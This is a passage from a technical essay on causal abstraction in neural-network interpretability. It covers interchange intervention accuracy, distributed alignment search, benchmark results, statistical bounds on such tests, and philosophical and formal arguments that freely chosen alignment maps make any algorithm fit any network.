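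| Only the simplest of the actions in the row above | D1 and D2 | A simplest action with effects the model doesn't predict |
| Those that meet the circular rule, except that they may create new dependencies | D4 | An action that links variables the graph keeps apart |

The last option cannot refute a model whose graph connects every pair of variables. Jørgensen and colleagues also construct an interpretation that gives up only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful.

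Choosing the simplest action seems closest to ordinary practice. If people in a study take up smoking and also start exercising hard, most of us would say the study no longer measures the effect of smoking. But this rule requires a definition of "simple". In one example, a figure goes to one of six positions, with a reward of 1 at positions 1, 3 and 5 and –1 at the others. The model records only whether the figure is on the left (positions 1 to 3) or the right, and predicts a reward of 1 two thirds of the time on the left. This prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose a left position at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the figure always goes to position 2 and gets –1, so the model is wrong.

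### Choosing ω for a network

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction usually rests on an infinite regress. Before ω can translate a low-level intervention, someone must decide which low-level intervention an action carries out. That seems to need a still more detailed model, which raises the same question again. They regard neural networks as an exception, because overwriting an activation is an unambiguous intervention. But other ways of changing language models can be ambiguous. For example, one could try several kinds of training to make a model more honest, and there is no shared convention for deciding whether these are the same intervention.

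The choice of ω can also bring the ambiguity back, even when every edit to the network is exact. With the inert neuron, someone could count swapping a between two inputs as swapping S only if the output changes as algorithm A predicts. Swaps between inputs with the same x1 + x2 would count, since both models then predict no change. All other swaps would be excluded, and A would fit perfectly.

The definition by Geiger and colleagues allows this, because it tests only the interventions that ω translates and lets τ and ω leave some states and interventions untranslated. This is useful because activations that no input produces need not stand for anything in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues limit this freedom in two ways. If a listed intervention leads to a state that τ doesn't translate, the test fails. And in their version of constructive abstraction, choosing the groups and the translation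 of their values determines ω, so nobody can adjust ω separately to rescue a result.

We still need to decide which interventions may be left out. Beckers and Halpern leave out interventions on mass alone because the match fails for them, which looks uncomfortably like Sofia's reasoning. But they also stop using their energy model to predict what changing mass alone will do, whereas the defender of total cholesterol still predicts what a higher total will do and rejects diets whose effects contradict that prediction.

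For the network that compares pairs of bits, a legitimate list of interventions could contain the empty intervention and those that set both units of a pair to a pattern that some input produces. We can write this list down before running any test, and its reason for excluding edits to single units doesn't depend on their results. But with this list, we can't use the algorithm to predict the effects of edits to single units. Likewise, a list that contains only swaps between real inputs doesn't support predictions about a steering vector many times longer than any natural difference.

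## How are the two conditions tested in real networks?

Most researchers who test trained networks use only swaps between real inputs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, gives the usual reason. A swap sets part of a network to a value that it takes on some real input, while added noise or an arbitrary constant may set it to a value that no real input produces.

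### What a swap tests

To test whether a hidden unit h plays the role of S in algorithm A, researchers make the same interchange intervention on the network and on A, then compare the outputs. With the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6), A gives 14, while the inert neuron gives 9, the offset network 15 and the override network 9, so all three fail. A network passes in general only if h depends on the inputs as S does and the output depends on h as Y depends on S.

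Suppose a network passes for every base and every source. Two sources with different sums must then give h different values, since otherwise the network's output after the swap would be the same for both, while A's would differ. We can therefore define τ by mapping each value of h to the sum of the input that produced it. Geiger and colleagues proved in 2021 that success on every pair makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the network, with a τ that covers only the activations that the tested inputs produce. Success on every pair also means that the network's outputs are correct without intervention, because each input also serves as its own source, and that swap changes nothing.

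### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom pass on every pair. Researchers therefore report the share of pairs on which the network passes, which is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(b, h ← h(s)) = A(b, S ← S(s)) ].

The sum is over the pairs of a base b and a source s in the test set D, which contains |D| pairs. N(b, h ← h(s)) is the network's output on b when h is set to the value it takes on s, and the other side of the equality is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

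An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sum S is then 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 2 a quarter of the time, so the base and the source have the same sum with probability 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8. A predicts that the swap will change nothing on those pairs, and swapping the inert neuron never changes the output, so the neuron scores 37.5%. With whole numbers from 1 to 10 as inputs, sums match less often and the same neuron scores 6.7%.

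On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Muratore and Mathis estimated the baseline by swapping random directions in the activations. One of the benchmark's variables is the carry in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, inserting the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Random directions scored 26% on this variable because of how the pairs were chosen. Half the pairs are random, and the answer should stay the same in about half of those. In the non-random pairs, the answer should always change, so a swap with no effect is right about a quarter of the time overall.

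The pairs on which the algorithm predicts no change help detect swaps that change too much, although leaving them out would give the inert neuron a score of zero. Another of the benchmark's tasks concerns the country, continent and language of a city. Inserting another city's continent should change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" but not the answer to a question about language. Half the prompts ask about the attribute that the swap targets. Copying the network's whole activation vector for one word changes all the attributes together, and this method scored between 45% and 53% on average across layers, about what a swap with no effect would score.

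### An early test on language

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the task of judging whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences came from templates with words such as "every", "no" and "not every". A tree-shaped algorithm finds the correct label by comparing matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases. Each of its variables records the relation between one pair of words or phrases.

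For example, the premise "every silly professor sells not every book" and the hypothesis "every silly professor sells not every chair" have the label neutral, because books and chairs are unrelated. If the source example has the same object in both of its sentences, the intervention inserts the relation "same" into the base run. The algorithm then treats the two sentences about the professor as identical and answers that the premise entails the hypothesis.

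The researchers trained two networks on 500,000 examples. BERT, a pretrained language model, correctly labelled 88.5% of a difficult test set, and a recurrent network correctly labelled 46.3%. For each variable in the tree, the researchers searched the layers and a restricted set of word positions for activations that behaved like it. At each location, they tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, using only examples the network had labelled correctly.

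Instead of IIA, they reported the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded in both directions and at least one swap changed the algorithm's answer. The abstraction is exact on such a set, so this measure can be much stricter than IIA. Suppose 1,000 examples form 500 couples, and swaps fail only between the two members of a couple. Then 99.9% of the pairs pass, but an exact set can contain at most 500 examples.

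BERT had a sizable exact set for nearly every variable, while the recurrent network's sets were much smaller. A probe could read the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every place the researchers examined, but swaps succeeded in only a few. They worked best in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object.

The result supports the claim that BERT partially uses the tree's variables, considered one at a time. Each test used a simplified algorithm with a single intermediate variable, so the tests didn't establish that BERT combines the variables as the full tree does. The researchers also found the exact sets by looking at the results, which makes it hard to predict whether a new example would belong to one.

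### Learning where the variable is

The search was slow, at a little over an hour for each of 154 combinations of a variable and a layer, and it considered only whole activation vectors. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced it with distributed alignment search, or DAS. DAS rotates the activations, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and then rotates back. If the rows of a matrix R are the directions to swap, all perpendicular and of length 1, the new activation vector is

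h_new = h_b + RᵀR(h_s – h_b),

where h_b and h_s are the vectors from the base and source runs. Only the component along the chosen directions changes. Training adjusts R by gradient descent until the network's output after each swap is as close as possible to the algorithm's prediction, and leaves the network's own weights alone.

The small network that checks whether two bits are both 1 shows why it matters to rotate the activations before swapping them. It stores the bits rotated by 20 degrees and outputs "true" if h1 + h2 – 1.8 is positive. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping in the source's first bit gives the algorithm two 1s, so it answers "true". If we swap the unit h1, the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 – 1.8 = –0.26 and answers "false". If we rotate the activations first and swap the coordinate that holds the first bit, the result is 0.08 and the network answers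 "true".

A wrong alignment can still score high when the output is only yes or no. Across all 16 pairs of inputs, swapping h1 fails only on this pair, so the wrong alignment has an IIA of 94%. Even a swap with no effect would score 75%.

Geiger and colleagues found alignments with an IIA of 100% on two tasks. One was to compare two pairs, as the hand-built network does. The other was a simple inference task in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one word, and the variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". They could not break down the comparison network's representation of "these two are equal" into representations of the two items, but they could separate the inference network's supposed entailment variable into the identities of the two words. Swapping in both words from another input also swaps in the relation between them, so the score is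 the same whether the network has already computed the relation at that point or computes it later.

### Results since 2025

Mueller and colleagues compared methods for finding variables in several language models. The table below gives some of their results, along with later results by Muratore and Mathis. Each cell shows the average IIA across layers in percent, with the best layer's IIA in brackets.

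| Variable | Model | Random directions | Whole vector | DAS | Muratore and Mathis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer, colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 16 (31) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 98 (100) |
| Position of the answer, colour questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 80 (91) |
| Position of the answer, colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 77 (93) | 76 (92) |
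| Position of the answer, science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 80 (92) |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 26 (26) | 29 (35) | 31 (35) | 38 (46) |

The 100% for the answer's letter is easy to reach, because in the last layers the activations at the end of the prompt already determine the output, so copying all of them copies the answer. The answer's position is a harder test. Suppose the correct option is second in the base question and fourth in the source question, and the two questions label their options with different letters. If the position is copied from the source, the algorithm outputs the letter of the base question's fourth option, which neither run would produce without the intervention. DAS scores far above the baseline here, which is good evidence that these models compute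 the answer's position and then look up its letter.

The evidence for a carry variable is weak. Mueller and colleagues judged the Gemma results to be at chance and saw only faint signs of success in Llama, perhaps because Llama, unlike Gemma, reads a multi-digit number as a single token. They suggested that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

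A competition on the same benchmark partly tested the second suggestion. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team added non-linear functions to DAS. In Llama, this raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70% and for its continent from 75% to 84%. For the carry, the simpler of the team's two methods scored 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS, and the team did not submit a result for the other. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find variables that the network doesn't have, so the gains need further checks.

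Muratore and Mathis removed the need for an executable algorithm, which DAS training normally uses to supply the right answer for each swap. The researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should move between them, and the method gets the rest from the network's output probabilities. With the same amount of data and training, it performed as well as DAS.

They also tested whether directions found with one set of option labels worked with others. With lower-case letters in both prompts, every swap succeeded. With digits in the source prompt and the original letters in the base prompt, 92% to 96% of swaps succeeded. But with digits in the base prompt, only 45% to 49% succeeded, although the model answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. The model apparently has another way to reach the answer when the labels are digits, and neither its accuracy nor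 the IIA on the original labels would have revealed this.

### Testing part of a network as the simpler model

The simpler model can also be part of the network, called a subcircuit. The translation is then easy, because each unit in the subcircuit corresponds to the same unit in the full network.

In a toy experiment, subcircuits 34 and 44 matched the full network equally well without interventions, even on noisy inputs and inputs outside the usual range. But when the experimenters set shared units to ordinary values, subcircuit 34's output followed the full network's slightly more closely than subcircuit 44's did. When they set the same units to extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because the units' tanh function is nearly flat at the extremes, so this test did not help tell the subcircuits apart.

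The experimenters also changed units outside the subcircuit, which should make no difference if the subcircuit explains the behaviour. Setting these units to ordinary values had little effect, but extreme values changed the full network's behaviour so much that every subcircuit failed. Subcircuit 34 had the best average across the four tests, but its lead was too small to settle which subcircuit is the better explanation. The average also depends on the weight given to values that the units never take without intervention.

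Mueller and colleagues test subcircuits of language models in a way that resembles the milder of the outside tests. They set everything outside the subcircuit to its value on another input and measure how much the resulting preference for the correct answer differs from the full network's. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the right name, the difference, averaged over subcircuits of different sizes, was 0.75 for random subcircuits and 0.02 or 0.03 for those that the best methods found.

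### What a comparison of outputs leaves out

IIA compares only outputs, whereas the interventional equation compares the whole translated state. As Muratore and Mathis point out, the algorithm's variables and the connections between them affect the score only through the algorithm's output after a swap. For example, an algorithm could compute S = x1 + x2, then D = S – x3, then Y = D + 2·x3. It gives the same output as A after any swap of S, so the two algorithms always have the same IIA for S. To find out whether a network computes D, one has to locate D and either compare its values or swap it as well.

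IIA can also miss errors that occur without intervention. Suppose a *self-checking network* stores x1 and x2 in two hidden units and outputs their sum plus x3, but adds 1 if both stored values equal the current inputs. Let τ take S from the sum of the two units. Without intervention, the stored values always equal the inputs, so every output is too high by 1. After a swap from a source with a different x1 or x2, at least one stored value differs from the current input, and the output is what A predicts. If the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, only 1% of base-source pairs agree on both x1 and x2. The IIA is therefore 99%, although the network's accuracy without intervention is zero.

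Training is unlikely to produce this network, but it shows why studies should report undisturbed accuracy beside IIA. Many studies instead drop the inputs that the network gets wrong. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues does so for both bases and sources, as the 2021 study of BERT did. This would leave no examples for the self-checking network, so the problem would be obvious. In less extreme cases, the filter makes the network and the algorithm agree on undisturbed outputs by removing the inputs on which they differ. Gemma-2 2B answers 65% of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, so its scores for the carry cover only those questions and don't show how it reaches its wrong answers.

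A network's mistakes can be informative if one compares the network with its own answers instead of the correct ones. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on science questions, including the roughly 20% that Gemma-2 2B got wrong. On 111 test pairs in which the model answered the source question incorrectly, directions trained on the model's own answer probabilities transferred its wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark's own score, which uses only questions that the model gets right, the directions trained on correct answers did slightly better, at 71.5% against 70.0%. An IIA computed against correct answers can therefore be higher for an alignment that follows the network's actual state less closely.

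### How large are the errors?

IIA treats an answer that is off by 1 and an answer that is off by 18 as equally wrong. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the size of the error instead. One chooses a distance between high-level states and computes

d = min over τ_U, max over u and i, of dist( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ).

The two routes through the interventional square give two results for each input u and each listed intervention i. The quantity d is the largest distance between these results, with the input map τ_U chosen to make that largest distance as small as possible. If d is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction of the low-level one. When α = 0, this is the exact definition.

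Suppose we measure the distance by the error in Y alone, give both models the same inputs from 1 to 10, and allow only swaps of S.

| Network | Undisturbed outputs correct | IIA | Average error after a swap | Largest error after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert neuron | 100% | 6.7% | 4.6 | 18 |
| Offset network | 0% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Override network | 100% | 6.7% | 4.6 | 18 |
| Self-checking network | 0% | 99% | 0.01 | 1 |

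The offset network has the lowest IIA, even though A predicts its output to within 1 on every swap. For someone who needs only a rough prediction, A is a better description of the offset network than of the inert neuron, but IIA ranks them in the opposite order.

Using the largest error can be too strict, because one rare input may determine it. Beckers and colleagues also average the error over inputs, while still taking the worst intervention. Another version uses the probability that the error exceeds some limit, which suits people who don't mind small errors. A third averages over the ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do that, so it should get very little weight.

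IIA is less strict than any of these because it averages over the interventions too. Suppose that a network adds correctly except that its hidden unit cannot exceed 19. Every swap from a source with a sum of 20 then fails. Only sources with x1 = x2 = 10 have that sum, and they make up 1% of all sources, so the IIA is still 99%. If we score each failure as 1 and take the worst intervention, the error is 1, the maximum. Reporting the IIA separately for each value of the variable would reveal the problem without extra computation.

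### How many swaps are enough?

Researchers estimate IIA from a sample of pairs, and many report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. If one fixes the number of pairs n in advance, then with probability at least 1 – δ the estimate is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

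of the true average. With 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 pairs, and it takes more than 18,000 pairs to reach a margin of 1 point. The formula is cautious, and scores near 0% or 100% allow tighter bounds. But small test sets are a real limitation. At one layer where Muratore and Mathis repeated their experiment, a single test pair was worth 0.8 points, which implies about 125 pairs. With so few, a score of 93% and one of 92% are practically indistinguishable.

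The formula also fails if one checks the results along the way and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, which are ranges that hold for every sample size at once. To build the more efficient kind, one imagines a gambler for each candidate value of the average, who starts with one unit of money and bets against that value as the results come in. If the candidate is correct, the probability that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ, so one can reject any candidate against which the gambler reaches that amount.

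Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The simpler models were compressed versions that kept some of the 512 units in the network's second hidden layer, and each swap exchanged a random selection of the kept units between two images. One version kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. Its estimated IIA was 99%, and 64 swaps were enough to establish that its IIA was at least 90%. A method based on the first formula needed 1,141 swaps to establish the same bound.

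That figure holds when each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped. When Asiaee raised the chance to 50%, the same compressed network scored 69%, and none of the compressed versions reached 90%. Both scores are correct, but they measure accuracy under different rates of swapping, so a report of IIA should state how the researcher chose the swaps. A researcher can test more of the swaps that seem especially likely to fail, then give each a lower weight so that the estimate still applies to the original distribution.

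Reporting the highest score from K places in a network also requires a correction. A simple one is to divide the permitted error probability δ by K for each place. The best-layer scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark are highest scores of this kind, chosen from several word positions in every layer. The averages across layers are less affected, though they still use the best word position in each layer.

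## If the map may be chosen freely, does every network implement every algorithm?

Philosophers raised this problem before anyone tested it on neural networks. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a limited number of internal states and a rule for which state follows which. If he is right, we learn nothing about a brain or a computer from the fact that it implements a particular automaton, because a rock implements the same one.

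### A rock that computes

We can map an automaton that switches between "on" and "off" once a minute onto a rock. We label the rock's complete physical states in seven successive minutes r1 to r7, then define "on" as being in r1, r3, r5 or r7 and "off" as being in r2, r4 or r6. Under this definition, the rock switches between on and off once a minute, just as the automaton does. To match another automaton, we group the states differently. The method requires all seven states to differ, and Putnam argued that they do, because a rock exposed to changing surroundings never returns to exactly the same state.

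The grouping is an alignment map τ, but it only makes the rock observationally consistent with the automaton on a single run. If someone heats the rock in minute 3, its state is not one of the original seven, and τ does not map it to any state of the automaton. The automaton's rule also specifies what would have happened if it had been off in minute 3, and nothing about the rock corresponds to that. The traffic light matched algorithm A on one input for the same reason.

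Putnam accepted that it is harder to show that a rock implements an automaton with inputs and outputs, since the rock must at least give the right outputs. But he held that any object that gives the right outputs implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour. By this standard, every network that correctly adds three numbers implements both A, which computes S = x1 + x2 first, and B, which computes T = x2 + x3 first.

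David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that implementation has to support counterfactuals. If an automaton goes from "off" to "on", then a system that implements it would have to move from any state that maps to "off" to a state that maps to "on", even if it is never actually off. This is a form of interventional consistency, because putting a system into another state and watching what follows is an intervention. It is a narrow form, because the state of a finite automaton has no parts, so the only interventions it covers replace the whole state at once.

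Chalmers showed that this is still too weak. Suppose one part of the rock, a clock, goes through a fixed series of states whatever else happens, and another part, a dial, stays wherever someone sets it. Let dial position 1 stand for starting the automaton in its "on" state, and position 2 for starting it in its "off" state.

| | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | on | off | on |
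| Dial at 2 | off | on | off |

If the clock and the dial are set to any of these combinations, the next state is the one the automaton's rule requires. Every counterfactual therefore holds, even though the dial only stays where it is set. The automaton's rule is contained in the table, which is τ. The same construction works for automata with inputs if the system also has a part that records past inputs.

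Chalmers therefore turned to automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. This requirement is close to constructive abstraction, which gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, and it allows interventions on one component at a time. A rock with a clock and a dial no longer easily counts as implementing such an automaton. Whether the reply succeeds now depends on what may count as a part. In trained networks the parts are seldom neurons, so researchers recode the activations and allow the resulting coordinates to count as parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this revives the triviality argument in a stronger form than Putnam's.

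### The argument for neural networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under five assumptions, listed below, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. Each layer may have its own recoding φ, which must be a bijection so that no information is lost. Each of the algorithm's variables then gets its own coordinate of the recoded layer. The interventions are swaps, which replace a value with the corresponding value from another run, including a run that itself contains a swap. The theorem does not cover fixing a coordinate at an arbitrary number, but most tests of real networks use only swaps.

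- **Countable inputs:** One could list the possible inputs, as one could list all texts or all digital images of a given size.
- **No lost information:** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the rest of the network to give it.
- **Enough room:** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
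- **Correct answers:** The network solves the task.

The second assumption looks the most demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights meets it with probability 1 if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. They also found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 given to a small trained network.

A small network shows how the proof works. It copies the inputs x1, x2 and x3, whole numbers from 1 to 10, into three hidden units and adds them in one step, so it never computes an intermediate sum. Suppose φ replaces *each* hidden activation with a number that encodes all three inputs, using two digits for each. On (1, 3, 5), the activations 1, 3 and 5 all become 10305, and on (4, 5, 6), all three become 40506.

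If we assign the first coordinate to S, τ reads S by decoding 10305 and adding 1 and 3. Every undisturbed run then matches, because each coordinate alone contains the whole input, and τ can compute from it any variable the algorithm specifies.

To swap S, we copy the first coordinate from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 3, 5), which gives 40506, 10305, 10305. We then have to undo the recoding to get activations back. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. Algorithm A predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so we choose 4.5, 4.5 and 5, which add up to 14 and which no input produces. We do the same for every other mixture, using different activations each time. This is always possible because infinitely many triples have any given sum.

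With this φ, the network agrees with A on every input and every swap. Other choices of φ make it agree with other algorithms. If the first coordinate stands for T, algorithm B predicts 1 + 11 = 12, and we choose activations that add up to 12. We can also fit an algorithm that first finds the larger of x1 and x2, then adds the smaller and x3. It predicts 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 after the swap.

The general proof treats each layer in turn this way. Ordinary runs and swaps produce only countably many activation vectors, so φ can give each of them a different number in every coordinate. By the third assumption and the continuity of the network, uncountably many activation vectors lead to each possible answer, so there are always enough unused ones.

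All the separate coordinates that Chalmers requires in his reply are present, but they don't prevent trivial implementations. The map τ computes the variables from a complete record of the input, and φ supplies the algorithm's answer whenever someone intervenes. If both maps are unrestricted, passing both tests shows little more than that the network gives the right answers and keeps its inputs distinguishable. This is nearly Putnam's conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs.

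### Finding such maps by training

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues extended distributed alignment search, which normally trains a rotation, and compared three kinds of φ. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best groups of them. The second is a linear map that rotates or reflects the activations. The third is a reversible neural network, which can also transform the activations nonlinearly. They scored each map by its IIA on new swaps.

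One task was to decide whether two pairs of items both match or both differ. Each item was a list of four numbers, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 units. Another task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are each true if the corresponding one of three pairs matches. One algorithm for this task, And-Or-And, has the variables "p and q" and "q and r". Another, And-Or, uses the equivalent formula "q and (p or r)" and has the variables q and "p or r".

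For the second task, Sutter and colleagues also trained networks on swaps so that their second layer would implement one of the two algorithms, then tested that layer against both. With linear maps, the algorithm the network had learned scored about 100%, and its rival scored much less. With non-linear maps, the rival scored as high as the learned algorithm, or almost as high.

| Network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
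|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to compare two pairs | Compare each pair, then the results | High in the first layers, much lower in the third | Nearly 100% in every layer |
| Trained to compare two pairs | Copy the first item, then do the rest | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random weights, same task | Compare each pair, then the results | Lower | Over 80% |
| Trained to implement And-Or-And | And-Or | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
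| Trained to implement And-Or | And-Or-And | About 65% | 100% |

Using the neurons without transforming them usually gave the lowest scores, but in the networks trained on swaps, it distinguished the two algorithms as well as the linear map did.

The fourth and fifth rows are the most damaging, because we know what the researchers trained the network to do and the better-scoring method cannot identify it. In the first row, with linear maps, one would conclude that the network makes its comparisons in early layers and that they are hard to isolate in later ones. With the non-linear map, we can find them equally well in every layer.

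The algorithm that copies the first item is an exception that the theorem does not predict. To recover the first item, a map has to use differences that the network has nearly erased. In the third layer, the closest activations for two inputs with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for two inputs with different answers. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% on those swaps, but on the full training set of 1,280,000 it could not get above 55%. The perfect map presumably exists, but it is close to a lookup table, and their reversible network was too small to store a table of that size.

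Their largest experiment used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. Each prompt introduces two people, for example Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on a million swaps, going through them twice.

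Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% at every size before training, when the weights were still random. In the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, a non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later in training. The linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

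A model with random weights doesn't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It also fails observational consistency, because its undisturbed answers are often wrong. The swaps don't detect this failure, as they didn't in the self-checking network, but checking accuracy on undisturbed inputs would. That check would not help with the networks trained on And-Or-And and And-Or, which answered more than 99.9% of undisturbed inputs correctly.

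Sutter and colleagues did not always find a good map. They repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model, each started from different random weights, and the search failed for one trained version that had learned the task. They suspect that they trained the map poorly. In the smallest random model, training the map made no progress for thousands of steps before the error suddenly dropped, so a failed search is weak evidence that no map exists.

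### Many explanations of one small network

Simpler maps can also leave the explanation ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations, and tested two ways of finding one. The first isolates a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the network's behaviour, and then interprets that circuit. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that matches it.

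Neither the search for circuits nor the search for algorithms gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, and a single algorithm could do so in several subspaces of the activations.

We can see how this happens in a hand-built network for "exactly one of p and q is 1". Let one hidden unit compute g = p + q, and let another compute k, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network answers yes if g – 2k is positive. Now add a copy of each unit, g′ and k′, and let the network answer yes if g – 2k + g′ – 2k′ is positive. If we delete units by setting them to 0, seven of the sixteen sets of remaining units still give the right answer on every input. Four of these sets contain one of g and g′ and one of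 k and k′, and the others contain three or four units.

The same g and k can also be interpreted in more than one way. We can read g as "at least one input is 1" and k as "both are 1", and have the algorithm answer yes if the first is true and the second false. Or we can read g as "both are 0" and k as "not both are 1", and have it answer yes if the first is false and the second true. Both descriptions pass every swap, and they differ only in that the labels are reversed, so it would be odd to ask which one the network *really* implements. Some of the ambiguity that such a count reveals is harmless in this way. The choice between And-Or-And and And-Or is not harmless, because no relabelling turns the variables of one into those of the other.

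The small network also shows that some algorithms don't fit even when the map is chosen freely. Consider an algorithm with the variables "p is 1 and q is 0" and "q is 1 and p is 0", which answers yes if either is true. On the base (0, 0), replacing the first variable with its value from the source (1, 0) should give yes, and replacing it with its value from (0, 1) should give no. But the hidden units hold the same values on both sources, g = 1 and k = 0, so no map of the hidden layer can produce different results. The network violates the assumption that it loses no information. We can test for this kind of violation, because a layer that discards a distinction cannot implement any algorithm that needs the distinction there, however powerful the map.

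### Comparing whole sets of implementations

Sun and Toneva ask when two networks share an algorithm, and they find the same problem. Their three-part Theorem E.1 concerns two models that give the same outputs on a task, each with a circuit that reproduces that model's behaviour.

1. Each circuit has a high-level description such that the two descriptions are the same up to a one-to-one relabelling.
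2. Some third model has a circuit that both of the original circuits describe at a higher level.
3. If each circuit has at least one unused variable, then the two circuits themselves are the same up to a one-to-one relabelling.

For the first part, Sun and Toneva describe each model as a single step from input to output. The models give the same outputs, so these descriptions are identical.

The second part runs both circuits side by side and averages their outputs, so for A and B the combined model outputs the mean of S + x3 and x1 + T. If we fix S at 9 in the run on (1, 3, 5), the combined model outputs 11.5, the mean of 14 and 9, whereas A predicts 14. This mismatch does not affect the proof, which covers only interventions on the input and the output. This part therefore depends on restricting the interventions as well as on choosing the map freely.

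The third part uses a one-to-one map between single real numbers and lists of real numbers of any fixed length. This map can pack every internal variable of the first circuit into the unused variable of the second. But nothing depends on that unused variable, so if fixing S changes the first circuit's output, changing the packed variable alone cannot reproduce that effect. The intervention map ω must therefore translate "fix S" into a change that also affects the output. An unrestricted ω may do this, just as φ supplied the right answers in the adding network.

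So if any level of description and any map are allowed, two networks share an algorithm whenever they give the same outputs. Sun and Toneva conclude that the level of description must be fixed and the permitted maps restricted. They propose comparing the sets of networks that implement each algorithm. Two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and the distance between two algorithms is the distance between their sets of implementations. Many circuits can fit one algorithm, and many algorithms can fit one circuit, so comparing a single circuit with a single algorithm does little to show which algorithm a network implements.

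Their procedure, Congruity, estimates this without naming any algorithm. It takes two networks and makes variants of each by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. It then measures how well a linear formula can turn one network's activations into another's. The score is near 1 if a network resembles its own variants no more than it resembles the other network, and 0 if it always resembles its own variants more.

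The 600 networks that detect permutations were a good test because Sun and Toneva knew which of six procedures each one followed. Pairs of networks that followed the same procedure got high scores. Pairs that followed different procedures averaged 0.43 when both procedures begin by sorting the list, and 0.01 when one sorts and the other looks for duplicates. Sun and Toneva also tested language models on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high.

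This is good evidence that Congruity picks up real differences. But Congruity cannot identify the shared algorithm, and it still depends on the choice of map. Sun and Toneva note that if every map is allowed, the set of implementations becomes as large as possible. The sets for different algorithms are then identical, so comparing them is pointless. Congruity distinguishes the procedures because it uses a linear formula to compare activations. Someone who rejects the restriction to linear maps will ask why this formula should be privileged.

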